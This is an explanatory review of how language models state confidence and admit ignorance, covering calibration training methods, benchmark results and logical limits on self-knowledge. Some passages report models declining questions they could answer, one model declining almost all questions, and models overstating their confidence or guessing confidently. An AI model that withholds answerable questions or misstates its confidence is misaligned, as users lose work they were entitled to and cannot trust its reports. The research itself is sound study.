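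The table compares the model before training, after training with right-or-wrong scoring, and after training with the new reward.

| Version of the model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
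| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The improvement in AUC matters more, because a model could have become calibrated by stating 62% confidence every time. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with right-or-wrong scoring to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

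The improvement carried over only partly to other questions, where the average gap of 21 percentage points is too large for a user to take the model's percentages literally. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

They also tried training on mathematics. In one version, they first showed the model 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This gave the lowest calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples and 47.8% before any training. Damani and colleagues suggest that the examples made the model forget some of what it had learned.

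### Rewarding agreement with the model's own answers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make a model's stated confidence match how consistently it gives the same answer, which they call *faithful* calibration. If a model says in 80% of attempts that a novelist was born in Lyon, it should claim about 80% confidence, regardless of where she was born.

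During training, the model answers each question several times and puts a confidence after every sentence. The training program checks what share of these confidences are close to the measured consistency, and the model itself has to predict that share. The program then computes

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If an answer is more faithful than the model's other attempts, the program multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the more accurately the model predicts what share of the answer's confidences are close. If three of four are close, the actual share is 0.75. A prediction of 0.75 then gives a multiplier of 2, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 1.75. This rewards the model for judging how well it has reported its own confidence. Other parts of the reward cover right answers, ordinary calibration and format.

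Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure people and things, and tested them on ten sets of questions, including mathematics. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. The same training without the multiplier gave 0.77 and 0.51, so the multiplier helped Qwen far more than Llama. GPT-5, which they gave special instructions but did not train, scored 0.61.

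These gains held up on new subjects better than those of Damani and colleagues, possibly because a model's consistency depends only on the model, while its accuracy also depends on facts it may not have. But a model can be consistently wrong, so a high score is no evidence that its answers are true. After training, Llama got 41% of the test questions right, compared with 69% for GPT-5.

The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues normally picked the questions where the model rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness still rose to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

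### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed only the instructions. They told a model that it would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and gain 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the probability that its answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than declining when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, which means p is above 70%. They also asked the model to state its confidence and gave it principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". Whenever a model declined, the researchers made it guess to see what it had withheld.

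Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the PopQA questions, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56.4% of the questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. This is a large improvement, but a calibrated model that followed the payoffs would have answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right, so at most about 30% of its answers would have been wrong.

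Changing the scoring showed that GPT-5 mini was not using the points to calculate when to answer. The points seem to work as a general hint to be careful. In a separate comparison, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering was worthwhile only above 99.4% confidence. The share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they offered 40 points for "I don't know" and only 1 for a right answer, the model should have declined every question, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right.

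### Declining questions the model could answer

Telling a model to be careful can make it withhold correct answers along with wrong ones. The table shows how GPT-5 mini would handle 1,000 PopQA questions, calculated from the rates that Zong and colleagues report. The last two columns apply the penalty rule. The confidence cut-off keeps only the answers in which the model stated the most confidence, and the researchers set it to keep as many answers as I-CALM did.

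| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined or withheld | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 453 | 517 | 30 | −64 | −1,098 |
| Confidence cut-off | 382 | 182 | 436 | 200 | −164 |
| I-CALM prompt | 364 | 200 | 436 | 164 | −236 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 226 | 64 | 710 | 162 | 34 |

Under the usual scoring, only right answers count, so the model scores best with no special instructions. When a wrong answer loses 1 point, the cut-off scores best, and when it loses 3, only the version that declines most often scores above zero. So whether a model declines too often depends on the penalty for mistakes. I-CALM did slightly worse than the cut-off on this model but better on the two others in the main comparison.

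A simple instruction to say "I don't know" made GPT-5 mini withhold 53% of the answers it would have got right. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B, an older open model, useless because it declined all but about 2 in every 1,000 questions.

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o lost 337 right answers by abstaining and avoided 229 wrong ones. By the same reasoning, this trade was worthwhile only if the penalty for each wrong answer would have been more than 337/229, or about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 60%.

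Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, sampled more responses to questions that Llama 3 8B had declined to answer. When the model did answer, it was right more than half the time on some of these questions and nearly always on a few. They argue that the usual rewards let a model decline questions it could answer, because those rewards treat every "I don't know" alike.

Their method bases the reward for "I don't know" on the model's other attempts at the same question. The training program uses the number of right and wrong answers among those attempts to estimate the probability Q that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50%. The reward for declining is 0.5 × (2Q − 1). If four other attempts are all wrong, Q is about 97% and declining earns about 0.47. If all four are right, Q is about 3% and declining earns about −0.47. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns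 −1, in both cases minus half the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result.

Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. The models could consult documents, so the result may not apply to questions answered from memory. Like Damani and colleagues' method, this one needs checked answers, so it cannot train a model on open questions.

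### What developers say they have changed

In December 2025, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash är smart* reported that OpenAI had made it a goal for future models to recognise what they don't know and say so. According to the article, this is hard to train because *reward models*, which rate answers during post-training, rarely score an uncertain answer above a confident wrong one. If so, developers would need to change these ratings as well as the benchmarks.

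Google made more specific claims when it announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that, in Google's internal tests, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as its predecessor, Argon. According to Anews' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google also says that Carbon states caveats about its methods instead of inventing missing evidence. A model can make fewer unsupported claims by learning more, judging its knowledge better or just saying less, and Google's figure does not distinguish between these explanations. Counting the correct answers Carbon withheld would help distinguish them.

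Independent testing supports the claim that Carbon is relatively good at this, but also shows that it has much room to improve. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon had the highest score on a test of factual recall and hallucination run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. It scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

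## How well current systems mark the limits of what they know

Carbon's score of 54 comes from AA-Omniscience, which tests how models handle facts they don't know. Models have clearly become better at admitting this kind of ignorance since 2025. There is less evidence, and most of it is older, about how they handle very hard questions, unanswerable questions and questions about the future.

### Obscure facts

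*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis built the test. A program running on GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative publications in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. It removed ambiguous questions and kept the set hard enough to challenge the leading models. In one question, models must give the heating value of coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton. Models answer from memory, without a search engine, and the testers tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

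Another model grades the responses. For the coke question, "24.8" is right, "28.0" is wrong, and "25" is partly right because it is not precise enough. The score is

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

Partly right answers and "I don't know" score zero. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so under the penalty rule described earlier, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

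In a November 2025 test of 36 models, each model's score was the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, with 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got slightly more right, 39%, but it guessed so often that about 49% of its responses were wrong.

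As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was third with 46. The table shows what these scores mean for every 100 questions.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
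| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 4.8 | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% | 24% |

Fable's row comes from its accuracy and score. It got 68 questions out of 100 right, and its score of 46 is the number right minus the number wrong, so it got 22 wrong. Carbon's row comes from its score and its *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined. Carbon's rate is 11%, so if it got c questions right out of 100, it got 0.11 × (100 − c) wrong. Subtracting the second number from the first gives its score of 54, so 1.11c = 65. Carbon therefore got about 58.6 right and about 4.6 wrong.

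The last column leaves out partly right answers. If Carbon gave four of them per 100 questions, counting them would lower its share of wrong answers only from 7.2% to 6.8%.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, which differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in 2025 because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. But it could answer so few questions correctly that more than half of its answers were wrong. When Fable lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time, but this happened so seldom that about three-quarters of its answers were right. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how often the model's answers are right. The last column of the table shows this, but Artificial Analysis does not feature it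 among its main results.

The scores of 4.8 and 54 come from different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company dropped the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores directly between versions. But most models score lower on the new version, so the change of questions cannot explain the rise. The newest models seem much better at this task, perhaps partly because developers have started to reward admissions of ignorance.

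Part of the gain comes from knowing more. Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate of all, 4%, so it answered at most about 4 questions in 100 wrongly. Its score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46, which means it answered at most about 48 in 100 correctly. Carbon therefore beat Argon by giving more right answers, although it also gave slightly more wrong ones. Google says Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, but that result came from other tests and does not seem to extend to recalling facts.

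The table also doesn't prove that Carbon is better than Fable at telling what it knows. Fable answered about 90% of the questions and Carbon about 63%, so Fable may only be less cautious. To find out, testers would need to know each model's confidence on every question, including the ones it declined. For every 100 questions, Fable gets about 9 more right than Carbon and 17 more wrong, so it is more useful only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

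Jackson and colleagues also compared open models of different sizes in 2025. Larger models knew more facts but did not consistently hallucinate less often. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a machine would learn to recognise its remaining gaps just by reading more.

All these results depend on the instruction to admit ignorance. Without it, models would probably guess more, as GPT-5 mini did when Zong and colleagues gave it no special instructions. But many chatbots can now search the web, so they could look up the heating value of coke instead of recalling it.

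### An exam written to defeat models

Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, is a test of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. A model has to give a percentage for its confidence in each answer. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, uses these percentages to calculate a calibration error. It groups answers with similar confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that were right. It then squares the gaps, which gives large ones extra weight, averages them and takes the square root.

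The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026. The last column below adds the approximate error for each model if it had always claimed 100% confidence, which is the share of questions it got wrong.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error | Error if it had always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
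| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |

Amazon released Nova Pro a month before the exam came out, so its 80% error gives a rough idea of where models stood at launch. The last column shows that much of the drop to around 50% in early 2026 came from getting more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was only four points lower than it would have been with full confidence in every answer. For GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was about 20 points, so they had made some progress in recognising their mistakes.

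The way the organisers chose the questions also makes models look worse. They tried candidate questions on the leading models of the time and kept those that the models failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. On an exam made up of those 100 questions, the model would be 90% confident and never right. This effect should be strongest for models like those used to select the questions, and weaker for later models.

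In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answer key for text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly confirmed this. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as wrong and overconfident.

Accuracy has since risen, and by August 2026 Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% on *Humanity's Last Exam*. That rise alone would reduce the calibration error of a model that always claimed certainty to about 45%. Artificial Analysis has since adopted HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Models are still asked for their confidence, but the reported results are for accuracy, so a developer that wants a good result has little reason to make that confidence more reliable.

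### Too sure of hard answers, not sure enough of easy ones

An exam of only hard questions cannot show whether models are overconfident in general. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on both easy and hard questions. The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their planned analyses before running it, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

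On average, the models stated 88% confidence but got 79% of answers right. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On school science questions and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the *hard–easy effect*.

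Law school puzzles differ from science questions in many ways besides difficulty, so the team also designed LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Given a person's sex and current age, the model estimates their age at death and the probability that this estimate is correct to within a given number of years. American life tables give the true probability. Widening the allowed error from 1 year to 20 makes the task easier.

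When the guess had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. At 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

A model can show this pattern without a general tendency toward overconfidence. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right. It is then 15 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. The same pattern appears, to a lesser degree, whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions.

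The models differed greatly in how far they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues calculated how much overconfidence rose as the best achievable chance of success fell. A value of 1 means roughly that a model's confidence did not respond to difficulty, and 0 means that it responded fully. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. On average, the five reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on LifeEval, almost exactly their success rate of 54.2%. The other six models stated 66.5% confidence on average and succeeded 52.8% of the time.

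This is encouraging, but LifeEval may suit reasoning models unusually well. The uncertainty comes from chance in the world, as with a coin toss, so a model that roughly remembers how death rates rise with age can work out the chance that a guess will succeed. A model that is unsure of a schoolteacher's birthday can't work out its chances this way and has to judge how reliable its own memory is.

Other tests gave similar results. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared the success rates of 12 models with estimates based on how much effort each model expected a task to take. Relative to actual success rates, all 12 models' estimates were more optimistic on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model's estimate was 1.5 percentage points too high on the standard tasks and 25.7 points too high on the hard ones. The Claude model's estimates were too low on both, but less so on the hard tasks. When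 asked directly for their confidence, 11 of the 12 models gave estimates that were too high even on the standard tasks.

Models can also misjudge which questions are hard. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They recognised the hardest problems as hard, but among the rest their ratings had little to do with whether they succeeded. The researchers then added a misleading detail, which hurt performance most on the problems the models had rated as easy. So a model's judgement that a question is easy may be unreliable when the question contains something misleading.

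### Questions with no answer

Every question in these exams has an answer, so a response of "I don't know" indicates a gap in the model's knowledge. Other questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. For example, no amount of arithmetic can answer "Anna buys some apples at 50 pence each. How much does she spend?" because the question doesn't give the number of apples.

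*AbstentionBench*, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, tests whether models decline to answer questions they cannot answer reliably. The team gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise, while others depend on facts that have changed or ask about things nobody knows. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science. Carefully worded instructions helped but did not solve the problem.

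The result for reasoning is surprising because reasoning models did far better than the others on LifeEval. One possible explanation is that reasoning models learn mostly from problems that have answers, so when a problem is missing a necessary number, they may supply a plausible one and carry on. This habit does no harm on LifeEval, where every question has a solution. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, though, and given the gains on AA-Omniscience, the finding may not apply to current ones.

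### Predicting what will happen

A model's answer to a question about the future can be checked once the outcome is known. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which tested five models on 300 such questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events such as elections and football matches. All the questions closed in a 46-day period after 1 October 2025. None of the models had training data from after that date, so they could not have memorised the outcomes. The outcome was "yes" for 40% of the questions.

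Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the outcome would be "yes". A model with 95% confidence that an event would not happen should therefore have answered "no" and given 5.

Nel reports very poor calibration, especially for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, which was right only 33.7% of the time when it expressed at least 90% confidence. He concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse and that only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a forecast that gave every event a 40% chance.

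These conclusions probably rest on a misunderstanding about the answer format. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a chance below 50% only once. It must usually have reported its confidence in its own answer, so when it was 95% confident in "no", it wrote 95, which was scored as a 95% chance of "yes". The 33.7% is the share of those questions whose outcome was "yes", not the share that GPT-5.2 answered correctly. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have done the same on many questions, while Claude mostly gave the chance of "yes", as instructed. The ranking therefore largely reflects which models used the scale as intended.

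Some of Nel's other figures avoid the problem because 95 and 5 both count as 95% confidence, but in opposite outcomes. The table uses those figures.

| Model | Answered "no" | Gave "yes" a chance below 50% | Right answers | Average confidence | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% |
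| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% |

All five models were still too confident, by 4 to 16 percentage points. With only 300 questions, Claude's gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. The last column is more worrying, since a calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when it claimed more than 90% confidence. But GPT-5.2's gap of about 15 points is much smaller than the one Nel describes, and Qwen's is slightly larger than GPT-5.2's, so the test gives little support for the idea that the longest reasoning harms calibration most.

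The models were also fairly poor at predicting these events. Someone who answered "no" every time would have got 60% right. Claude's Brier score was 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 it would have scored by giving every event a 40% chance. Claude could therefore be close to calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones very well. Nel quotes scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for the best human forecasters, but on different questions. A comparison with Kalshi's prices for these 300 events would have been fairer.

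The five models are about a year old, and newer ones may forecast better. A repeat of the test would also need to make the confidence scale harder to misread, for example by asking for the chance of "yes" and leaving out the separate answer.

### Questions that nobody can mark

The ideal machine could get a perfect score on AA-Omniscience without having to recognise any limit to its knowledge, because every question comes from a publication it has read. The test would not cover unrecorded knowledge, such as what the ferryman knows about the sandbank. If an examiner interviewed him to add a question about it, the answer would then be recorded.

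When textbooks contain an error, as they did when they said humans have 48 chromosomes, a test's answer key can contain the same error. The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam suggest that something similar still happens, though specialists can find and correct those answers.

Forecasting tests can only cover open questions that will be settled soon. Nel's questions all closed within seven weeks, whereas physicists may take decades to find out what dark matter is made of. *AbstentionBench* includes questions that nobody can answer, but its graders mark "nobody knows" as the correct response. That answer also relies on the published record, and it can be false, as it was for the "open" Erdős problems that already had published solutions. No grader can test a system on questions that nobody has thought to ask.

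The hard–easy effect is a reason to doubt that a model that is well calibrated on questions people can mark will also be well calibrated on questions they can't. If confidence falls more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, a model that is well calibrated on obscure facts could be far too confident about dark matter. The effect nearly disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 on a task where a model could calculate its chance of being right, but nobody has a table for calculating that chance on questions about dark matter.

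## Limits on self-assessment that more data does not remove

Better training may close many of the gaps that these tests reveal. But five arguments about self-assessment, drawn from logic, probability theory and the history of science, would apply even to a machine that held all human knowledge. Each rules out less than it first seems to.

### Not knowing that one does not know

*Negative introspection* is the principle that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. If it held for the ideal machine, the machine could find every gap in its knowledge by examining itself.

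The principle that a machine knows what it doesn't know fails when the machine is confident of something false. A machine that had read the biology books of 1950 would have been sure that humans have 48 chromosomes. Because this is false, the machine could not have known it, but it would have thought it did and so been unaware of its ignorance.

The principle also fails when a question has never come up. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses an example that the economist Oliver Hart gave about his own house. Someone signs a contract for a new house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know, because he has never thought about the regulations.

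Everyone is in this condition with respect to questions they have not thought to ask. Dekel and colleagues call it *unawareness* and prove that the standard way of modelling knowledge in economics cannot represent it.

In a standard model of knowledge, each way the world might be is called a state, and a claim is the set of states in which it is true. A person knows the claim if it is true in every state he considers possible.

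Dekel and colleagues use Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson to illustrate the difficulty. A house has a dog that barks if a man breaks in and a cat that howls if a strange dog gets in. One night neither animal makes a sound, and Holmes concludes that there was no intruder. Watson doesn't see that the silence means anything, so he still considers all three states possible: a man, a dog or no intruder.

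On the silent night, Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out the state in which a man broke in and the barking told him so. Treating this as unawareness has an absurd consequence in the model. The silent night is the only state in which Watson is unaware of the human intruder, and it is also the only state in which there was no intruder. "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" and "there was no intruder" are therefore the same claim in the model. Since Watson is aware that there may have been no intruder, the model implies that he is aware of being unaware of the human intruder.

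No other standard model avoids the problem. Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about a person who is unaware of a claim:

- He doesn't know the claim, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
- He can't know that he is unaware of that particular claim.
- He is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the house buyer is unaware of the regulation. Then he is also unaware of the claim "I am unaware of the regulation", so he doesn't know that he doesn't know this claim. But nobody can know such a claim about himself, so "I don't know that I am unaware of the regulation" is true in every state. In a standard model, that makes it the same claim as "either it will rain or it won't", which everybody is assumed to know. The buyer therefore does know that he doesn't know the claim, which is a contradiction. So in a standard model he can't be unaware of the regulation, or of anything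 else.

Even if an economist drops the assumption that everybody knows such trivial truths, and assumes only that people know whatever follows from what they know, a buyer who is unaware of the regulation must know nothing at all. A trivial truth follows from anything, so a buyer who knew even one thing would also know the trivial truth about the regulation.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the contradiction by using several lists of states, some with richer vocabularies than others. The buyer's list might mention only the price and the completion date, while his architect's also mentions regulations. The buyer knows every trivial truth he can express in his own vocabulary, but he can fail to know that the regulations either allow the driveway or don't, because his vocabulary doesn't include regulations.

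In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) dispute the original conclusion. They distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may be inadequate for only one of them.

The theorem creates a problem for a machine that spreads its probabilities over a fixed list of possibilities, because the machine can't represent its unawareness of whatever the list leaves out. But the theorem doesn't rule out the machine knowing that it must be unaware of something. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson could know he is unaware of something without knowing what it is.

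Unawareness also ends as soon as somebody raises the subject. Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of the possibility of AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. People could likewise help the machine by asking it questions it had never considered.

### A truth that the machine cannot identify as missing

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that applies to any knower, however much it has read. If p is a truth the machine doesn't know, for example that the ferryman's sandbank lies north of the pier, then the sentence "p is true and I do not know p" is true, but the machine can't know it.

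1. Suppose the machine knows that p is true and that it does not know p.
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So the machine knows p, and it also knows that it does not know p.
3. Nobody can know something false. Since the machine knows that it does not know p, it does not know p.
4. The machine therefore both knows p and does not know p, which is impossible. So it cannot know the original sentence.

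With K for "the machine knows that", the proof is:

K(p and not Kp) → Kp and K(not Kp) → Kp and not Kp

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* states that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, there is also a truth nobody could know. Philosophers have used this result against the view that all truths are knowable. Routley (2010) uses it in *Necessary limits to knowledge* to argue for a limit on all knowledge, human or non-human.

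The machine can still know that it doesn't know *whether* p. It can search the record, find nothing about the sandbank and conclude that it doesn't know which side of the pier the sandbank is on. It then knows that one of two sentences is true: "The sandbank is north of the pier and I don't know it" or "The sandbank is not north of the pier and I don't know that". To tell which is true, it would have to know where the sandbank is. So the machine could list any number of questions that it can't answer, but it could never identify a particular truth as one that it doesn't know.

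The ferryman, by contrast, can know that the sandbank is north of the pier and that the machine doesn't know it. But pooling everyone's knowledge doesn't remove the limit. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance* describes the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's argument that if one person doesn't know one fact and a second person doesn't know another, neither knows both facts together. If we add one missing fact for every other person and machine, we get a long combined fact that nobody knows. By Fitch's proof, nobody could identify it as an unknown truth.

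The proof applies only to knowledge, so it does not affect probabilities. The machine can think it very likely that a certain schoolteacher was not born on 29 August and still recognise that it doesn't know this. It can also be well calibrated, and decline to answer questions, without identifying truths it doesn't know. And if the ferryman tells it that the sandbank is north of the pier, the machine can know this and also know that it didn't know it yesterday.

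It might be harder to know which questions will stay open. In *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, Raleigh discusses an idea he finds in Rescher and the American philosopher Charles Peirce, that we can't identify particular scientific questions that nobody will ever answer. This is plausible, because saying that nobody will ever find out what dark matter is makes a claim about instruments and theories that don't exist yet. Learning more also creates new questions, and Rescher (2009) remarks in *The Reach of Ignorance* that the scope of people's ignorance grows as they learn.

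### A forecaster that is certain of its own calibration

If the machine can't identify the truths it lacks, it might at least judge whether its probabilities are calibrated. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that one kind of ideal reasoner, a coherent Bayesian that learns the outcomes of its forecasts, must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

The reasoner is a Bayesian weather forecaster whose probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. If they didn't, he could accept a set of bets as fair and be certain to lose money on them. Every evening, he states the probability of rain the next day, given all the weather so far. An examiner selects some of the days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows the evening before. She might select all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days that follow a rainy day.

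Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to passing the examiner's test in the long run. He passes if, as she selects more days, the share that turn out rainy approaches the average forecast for those days.

A forecaster expects his errors to cancel out. If he gives a 30% chance of rain, his error is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. By his own probabilities, his expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, and it is zero every day, whatever has happened before. The variance of a single day's error is at most 1/4, so by his own reckoning the average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). For 10,000 days, that is at most half a percentage point.

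A coherent forecaster therefore cannot treat a bad record as evidence that his current probabilities are miscalibrated. Suppose that every evening he names a temperature that he thinks the next day has a 50% chance of exceeding. If the weather is warmer than his figure on 80 of the first 100 days, the chance of this by his own probabilities was about one in two billion. But he has already taken those 100 days into account in choosing tomorrow's figure, and he must still think that tomorrow has a 50% chance of exceeding it. Dawid points out that the forecaster would be incoherent if he then corrected his figures to match his record.

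This certainty comes from coherence, not skill. In a published comment on the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is perfectly coherent, so by Dawid's theorem he must be as certain of his calibration as a coherent expert meteorologist. So if an ideal Bayesian machine assured its users that it was calibrated in the long run, the assurance would give them no information.

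Dawid was troubled by his own result because a coherent forecaster must assign zero probability to being miscalibrated, even though miscalibration is clearly possible. He wondered whether some coherent forecaster could use its record so well that it could never be miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved that no such forecaster exists.

The philosopher Gordon Belot makes a stronger criticism in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013). He imagines a hostile Nature that makes it snow whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, and at no other time. Every method that always makes the same forecast from the same data fails badly against it. Forecasts don't affect the real weather, but they can affect what people do. If a trusted machine predicted a 90% chance of a traffic jam, enough drivers might stay at home to prevent it.

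Belot also proves that a method's failures are common in a topological sense. He considers a game in which two players take turns to add days to an endless record of snowy and dry days, each adding as many as they like. One player always does the opposite of the forecast, and continues until the average error is at least 25 percentage points, either on the days with forecasts below 50% or on the others. She can do this whatever the other player has done, so the forecasts never become calibrated. This makes the set of records on which the method is calibrated *meagre*, the topological term for negligibly small. Yet a Bayesian forecaster is certain that the real record belongs to this set. Belot concludes in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

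One reply is that a set can be small in this sense and still have a probability of 1. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, gives the example of a fair coin tossed forever. The sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half have a total probability of 1, but they form a meagre set. By Belot's standard, the share of heads typically does not settle at one half, yet nobody would call it arrogant to expect that it will. This greatly weakens the charge of arrogance, but it doesn't make the machine's assurance any more informative.

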